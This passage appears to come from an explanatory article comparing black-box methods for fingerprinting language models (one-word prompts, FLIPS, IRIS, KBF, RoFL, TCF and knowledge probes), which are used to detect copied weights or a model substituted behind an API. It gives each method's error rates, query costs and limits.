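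A higher threshold rejects fewer true claims but accepts more false ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where true claims are rejected as often as false ones are accepted. Each test collects 15 answers per combination of task and language. Across 165 models, the equal error rate was 7.3% with all 40 combinations (600 queries), 10.6% with eight (120 queries) and 23.3% with one (15 queries). The whole study made about 326,000 requests and cost less than $35.

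An equal error rate of 7.3% is good for initial screening but too high for an accusation. It also measures how well the test tells whether two sets of answers come from the same model, not whether one model descends from another. Bruckner tested true claims by comparing two halves of the answers from one unchanged model, and false claims by comparing every model with every other, including its close relatives. Accepting a base model's descendant therefore counted as an error.

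Bruckner examined ancestry separately, by checking whether each model's nearest neighbor belonged to the same documented family. It did for 59.5% of the models, compared with 18.4% expected by chance. The test placed Cogito v2.1, which its makers trained from DeepSeek V3, closest to three DeepSeek models. But heavy further training can erase the resemblance, as it apparently did for Nvidia's Nemotron.

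It also found a distance of 0.141 between an open Qwen model and Palmyra X5, which Writer sells as its own model. That distance is typical of two halves of one model's answers. This is a good reason to investigate, but Bruckner presents it as a statistical deviation and makes no accusation. The answers alone can't show whether Writer built on Qwen's weights or the service delivered another model under Palmyra's name.

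### Random sequences and the settings of a model

Requests for randomness also reveal how an operator runs a model. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) asks models for a long random sequence of two symbols, such as 0 and 1 or "car" and "sun". It calculates 57 statistics for each sequence, many from a standard set of tests for random number generators, and trains a classifier to recognize the source. With 32 queries, the classifier picked the right configuration 77% of the time, out of 237 configurations of 25 models.

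Many of these configurations differed only in temperature or system prompt. Temperature was fairly easy to recognize because it changes how regular the sequences are. The classifier identified 97.7% of samples at a temperature of 0.4 and 71.5% at 1.0. FLIPS is meant for regulators, who need to know whether a company still runs a model in the configuration they examined. Someone looking for copied weights instead needs a test that gives the same result at any temperature.

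The sequences do carry information about the model itself. FLIPS confused one base model with another only about 1% as often as random guessing would, and most of its errors concerned the system prompt or quantization. However, the benchmark contains no ordinary fine-tuned versions, so it doesn't show whether such versions keep their source's patterns. FLIPS was also poor at detecting configurations it hadn't seen before, which would include any secretly modified copy. It flagged 41% of the samples from these configurations, and only 23% of its flags were correct.

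Sensitivity to settings can also cause errors in tests that only check which model a service runs. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents IRIS, another test based on random answers. When Fang and colleagues changed the system prompt, temperature or added documents, IRIS rejected the genuine model in 6 of 30 trials, while KBF rejected it in none.

### Comparison with rare prompts

| Method | Persistence after fine-tuning | Agreement of other models | Appearance | Queries |
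|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | 20–100% of responses on nine public derivatives | None on five models | Gibberish | 10 |
| KBF | Untested | 44–79% of answers | Ordinary factual questions | 105–681 |
| TCF | 43–68% of answers on average | 10–31% on average | Exam questions with an odd prefix | 20 |
| One-word prompts | Mixed evidence from known descendants | 7.3% of different pairs accepted | Ordinary requests, repeated many times | 120–600 |
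| FLIPS | Untested | Base models rarely confused | Harmless but unusual request | 32 |

RoFL has the lowest accidental agreement in the table and uses the fewest queries, because a single match on a nine-token reply can be strong evidence. The other methods need many answers because each one is weak evidence. KBF sends up to ten questions per request, so its 681 questions for Claude Opus 4.6 fit into about 69 requests. Its questions are also cheap to replace. Fang and colleagues spent $7.07 to produce 3,696 of them for six leading models, whereas finding one TCF prompt took 20 minutes of computation.

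Ordinary questions may also survive fine-tuning better than strange ones as fingerprints, though nobody has yet measured this properly. Fine-tuning that changes how a chatbot handles gibberish need not change the boiling point it gives for an obscure chemical, although fine-tuning on chemistry might. If the chatbot starts adding a polite opening sentence, that won't matter as long as the tester extracts only the number.

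A question that looks natural can still stand out if someone sends it hundreds of times, or sends a long series of unrelated technical questions in one fixed format. Fang and colleagues therefore tried rewriting their questions in everyday language and sending them one at a time. The test still detected all ten substitutions and rejected none of the five genuine models. Bruckner expects one-word prompts to work when reworded too, but left that experiment for later.

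KBF is still not a test for copying as it stands. Like other reseller tests, it starts by assuming that the two models are the same, so its record of no false positives doesn't show how often it would accuse an innocent developer. It would probably label a fine-tuned descendant "different", as it did with all 12 substitutions within a model family in the main experiment. That result is correct for a customer who paid for the original, but it doesn't help an owner trying to detect copying.

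To test for descent with the same questions, the owner would have to check whether the suspect agrees with the source more than independent models do. Because independent models' agreement can reach 79%, a copy that has lost some of the source's answers would be hard to distinguish from them. Comparing only wrong answers should help, as with the bamboo slips. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put about 1,300 factual questions of increasing obscurity to 201 models. Li reports that agreement on wrong answers to rare facts distinguishes between models that share weights, models with a common base but different further training, and models retrained independently.
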